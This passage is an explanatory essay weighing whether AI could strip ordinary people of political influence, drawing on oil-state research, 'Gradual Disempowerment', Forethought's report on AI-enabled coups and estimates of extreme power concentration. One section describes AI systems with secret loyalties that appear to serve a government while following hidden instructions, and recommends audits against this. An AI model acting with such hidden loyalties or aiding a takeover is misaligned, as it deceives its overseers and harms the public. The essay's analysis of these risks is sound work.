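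Oil states come closer to the situation that AI might create, because their rulers can live on revenue that takes few workers to produce. In *The Oil Curse* (2012), the political scientist Michael Ross found that oil-producing countries were about 50% more likely than others to have autocratic governments. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo had earlier followed countries over a much longer period and found no general tendency for oil to make them less democratic. Ross and Jørgen Andersen replied that the effect appeared only after the 1970s, when governments took over oil industries from foreign companies and began to receive far more of the revenue. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one.

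A ruler with oil wealth can still fear protest. In 2011, as protests spread through the Arab world, Saudi Arabia banned demonstrations and promised about $130 billion in spending on housing, jobs and other benefits. Qatar is harder for the theory to explain, because foreigners do most of the work there but have almost no political power, while citizens, about one in ten residents, receive generous benefits. A government can deport a foreign worker and hire another. Workers therefore gain little from being useful unless they are also hard to replace, and AI could make many more people easy to replace.

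### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment*, which Duvenaud wrote with Jan Kulveit and four others, extends this reasoning from governments to the rest of society. It argues that economies, cultures and states serve people partly because people influence them through choices such as voting and buying, and partly because they cannot run without people. Both sources of influence would weaken as AI takes over more of the work, even if no AI system rebels and nobody plans the result.

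The process could begin in the economy. A company that replaces staff with cheaper AI can undercut one that does not, so even owners who would rather keep their staff may have to replace them. Suppose a country's total income is 100, of which 60 is wages, and AI raises total income to 800 and wages to 80. Workers would earn a third more, but their share of income would fall from 60% to 10%, so firms would have more reason to make what AI businesses and their owners want. In a worse case, those businesses would bid up the price of land and energy until many people could not afford to live.

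Competition explains why firms would adopt AI, but decisions about tax and ownership would determine who got the profits. *Power and Progress* makes a similar argument about earlier machines. If every citizen owned a share of the AI companies, wages could fall without ordinary households losing their spending power. It is also unclear how soon wages might fall. *AI's Economy and Its Political and Institutional Consequences* (2026) finds that forecasts of which jobs are vulnerable differ widely. It also finds that AI's need for computing power has already concentrated capital and given technology companies more reason to seek influence over their regulators.

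In culture, people have always written the songs and sermons and chosen which to pass on. An idea that badly harmed its believers tended to die out with them. AI can now write, recommend and discuss ideas without suffering from the bad ones, so harmful ideas might spread more easily. Media companies compete for attention, so they have reason to use whatever holds it, but their users and lawmakers can still set limits. There is little evidence for this step of the argument. The persuasion experiments mostly measured single conversations, and in the one with expert persuaders, most of AI's effect disappeared within ten months.

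A government that got most of its revenue from AI companies would have less reason to educate its people or keep them healthy. If AI replaced soldiers and officials, fewer people would be in a position to refuse orders, and protests would be much less effective. Laws might also become too complicated for people to follow if AI systems wrote and interpreted them.

The military competition Dafoe describes could push states to automate their armies. It explains less well why a state would use machines against its own citizens, because a foreign rival gains little when a government sends human officers to a demonstration. Automating the riot police would mostly be a domestic political choice.

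*Gradual Disempowerment* argues that these changes could combine so that people's remedies against companies and governments fail together. Today, voters can push the government to regulate a company that mistreats its workers, and workers can strike to put pressure on a government that ignores voters. But AI companies would have more money for lobbying, a government that relied on their taxes would protect them, and a culture largely made by AI might persuade people to accept the result. Rulers might lose control too, since a president who lets AI make decisions because rival governments do may find it too damaging to overrule. The paper argues that humanity could lose its influence permanently and might not survive.

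*Why do we need social singularity?* objects that such accounts assume AI will progress without interruption while people steadily lose influence. A financial crash, a war or a public backlash could interrupt either process. But an interruption would help only if people used the time to strengthen their position. A company that had already closed its training programmes and dismissed its experienced staff could not easily go back to relying on people.

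### Taking power deliberately

Some researchers worry more about people who might use AI to take power on purpose. *AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 report from the Oxford research group Forethought, identifies leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials as the most likely plotters, and argues that they could succeed even in established democracies.

Coups have always needed many helpers, who may not cooperate. On 3 December 2024 South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent soldiers to parliament. Many of them were slow to act, enough members got inside to vote against the decree, and Yoon withdrew it about six hours after announcing it. Armed forces also largely decided the outcome of the protests in Nepal and Madagascar. If military robots obeyed one person, soldiers would no longer decide such outcomes.

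Forethought also warns that AI systems could have secret loyalties, appearing to serve a government or company while following someone else's hidden instructions. Senior officials might also keep the most capable systems for themselves and use them to develop weapons and plan a takeover. The report recommends that AI projects audit their systems for secret loyalties and share access to the best ones, and that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. These measures could stop a plot, but they would do little about millions of separate decisions to replace staff with AI.

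*Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026), a November article for Forethought's newsletter, estimates a chance of about 23% that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future, assuming that superintelligence arrives this century and that AI systems reliably do what the people controlling them intend. Someone who thought there was a 40% chance that both assumptions hold would get about 9% (0.4 × 23%), plus the risk in cases where either one fails.

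More than half of the estimated risk involves a head of government. The two most likely routes are that an autocracy overtakes the democracies in AI and that a democratic leader allies with a leading AI company. Routes involving only company leaders add up to about 8%, mainly because a company's own government could notice the danger and stop it.

These numbers are one author's judgement, based on gut estimates and a simple model whose inputs are also gut estimates, and the article gives wide ranges. Nobody can check them against past cases, because no group has ever controlled the whole world. The ranking of the routes is more useful than the total, since readers can at least examine the reasons for it. Duvenaud gives a 70–80% chance of "doom" by 2100, but he defines doom as the destruction of much of what humanity values, which could happen without any small group taking power.

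*Could a company overpower nations?* (Cotra, 2026) takes the danger from companies more seriously. The leading AI companies are now within a few months of one another in capability, which makes it hard for any of them to dominate. But if AI began to speed up AI research, a small lead could become a large one. If progress became ten times as fast, a company three months ahead would have a lead equal to 30 months of progress at today's pace. Its government would have to notice and act within those three months.

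### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that AI will replace people so quickly or so completely. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish between inventing AI methods, developing useful products and adopting those products, which requires organisations to change how they work. Electric motors did little for factories until owners redesigned the buildings and the work around them, which took decades. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread at a similar pace, while people spend more of their working time directing and checking it.

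AI has improved very quickly since they wrote the essay, but their argument is mainly about adoption, so this does not settle the matter. Slow adoption would not disprove *Gradual Disempowerment* either. If the change took 40 years instead of four, a country with elections every four years would have about ten chances to respond instead of one, but its voters might waste them all.

It is harder to know whether people will keep checking AI when stopping would save money. Narayanan and Kapoor expect careless companies to lose business. Their example is self-driving cars. Cruise failed after one of its taxis badly injured a pedestrian, while Waymo, which had a better safety record, expanded. Customers, regulators and courts can punish a company for a dangerous car. But those pressures would not stop a bank from replacing its staff with reliable AI, because no customer would suffer, even if thousands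 of firms making the same choice left workers with much less political influence.

### Whether voters could control AI's owners

People who lose their jobs keep the right to vote. A parliament could tax AI companies, break them up or take them over, and data centres are large buildings that police can enter. The treatment of pensioners in rich democracies gives some reason for hope. They do little paid work and no military service, yet governments spend more on them than on almost any other group, partly because so many of them vote. However, pensioners are a minority in societies that still depend on everyone else's work, and most of them paid taxes for decades.

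Voters could also keep their rights but lose interest in using them. An 80,000 Hours interview with Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, describes a future United States in which elections continue and the candidate who offers the most attractive benefits wins. People are growing richer and do not object. A few oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment and shape what everyone else believes, an arrangement similar to Qatar's but with elections.

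Governments sometimes decline to use the power they have. On 29 September 2026, AI executives and Donald Trump signed a commitment that Görgen (2026), in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*, describes as "morally binding". It leaves audits to the companies' own boards, and no public authority receives reports or can impose penalties under it. Görgen argues that self-regulation has become state policy. But an elected president made that choice and a later one could reverse it, so the commitment is weak evidence that voters have lost legal power over AI's owners.

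Citizens might have little time to use their political power. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) predicts that AI will compress a century of technological progress into less than a decade, while elections and legislatures keep to their usual schedules. At ten times the normal pace, a four-year term would contain 40 years of technical change. The paper therefore recommends that governments act in advance by spreading data centres and chip production across democratic countries and keeping the best AI available to many different groups.

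### What open models can and cannot spread

Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computers. According to *Advanced AI possible futures*, by the European think tank CFG, such models help prevent the concentration of power but require stronger defences against misuse. If an open model can match a company's best system within a few months, the company cannot keep its advantage for long or cut off a critic's access to capable AI.

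However, an open model does not come with the chips to run it. If a government runs a model on a million chips and a citizens' group runs the same model on a hundred, the government can get 10,000 times as much work out of it. The government also has an army. Dictators can download the model too. Open models therefore limit AI companies more than they limit governments, and nonplus estimates that most of the risk involves a head of government.

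### What to look for early

If AI were freeing rulers from needing their people, the change should appear in tax figures before constitutions. Personal income taxes and social security contributions supply about half of government revenue in the average rich country, and company taxes about an eighth. If most revenue began to come from a few AI companies, those governments would become more like oil states. They are still far from that point, since 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* points out that no company yet earns as much as 1% of the world's GDP.

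*Gradual Disempowerment* proposes measuring AI's share of the economy separately from that of human labour and other capital. It also proposes tracking how many major company decisions AI makes and how much money it spends without supervision. Researchers could measure AI's role in culture by how much of what people read and watch comes from it. In government, they could measure how complex laws have become and how far courts and security forces rely on AI.

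The order of events would matter as much as the measurements. If the theory is right, rulers' need for workers, taxpayers and soldiers should fall first, and concessions to citizens should shrink afterwards, most of all where the need had fallen furthest. If a government restricted voting while wages kept their share of national income, automation would be a poor explanation for the restriction. Democracy had already begun to decline in many countries before AI did much work, so further decline alone would not confirm the theory.

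Changes in the police and army would be especially informative. Chinese police forces that bought facial recognition hired fewer officers, but they still needed people to act on what it found. A force that could break up a large protest on one person's orders, with nobody in between able to refuse, would be a clearer warning. Strikes would be another test, because a government that no longer needed the strikers could wait for them to give up. The theory would look much weaker for established democracies if AI put many people out of work and voters in several countries responded by taxing the owners of AI and sharing out the money.
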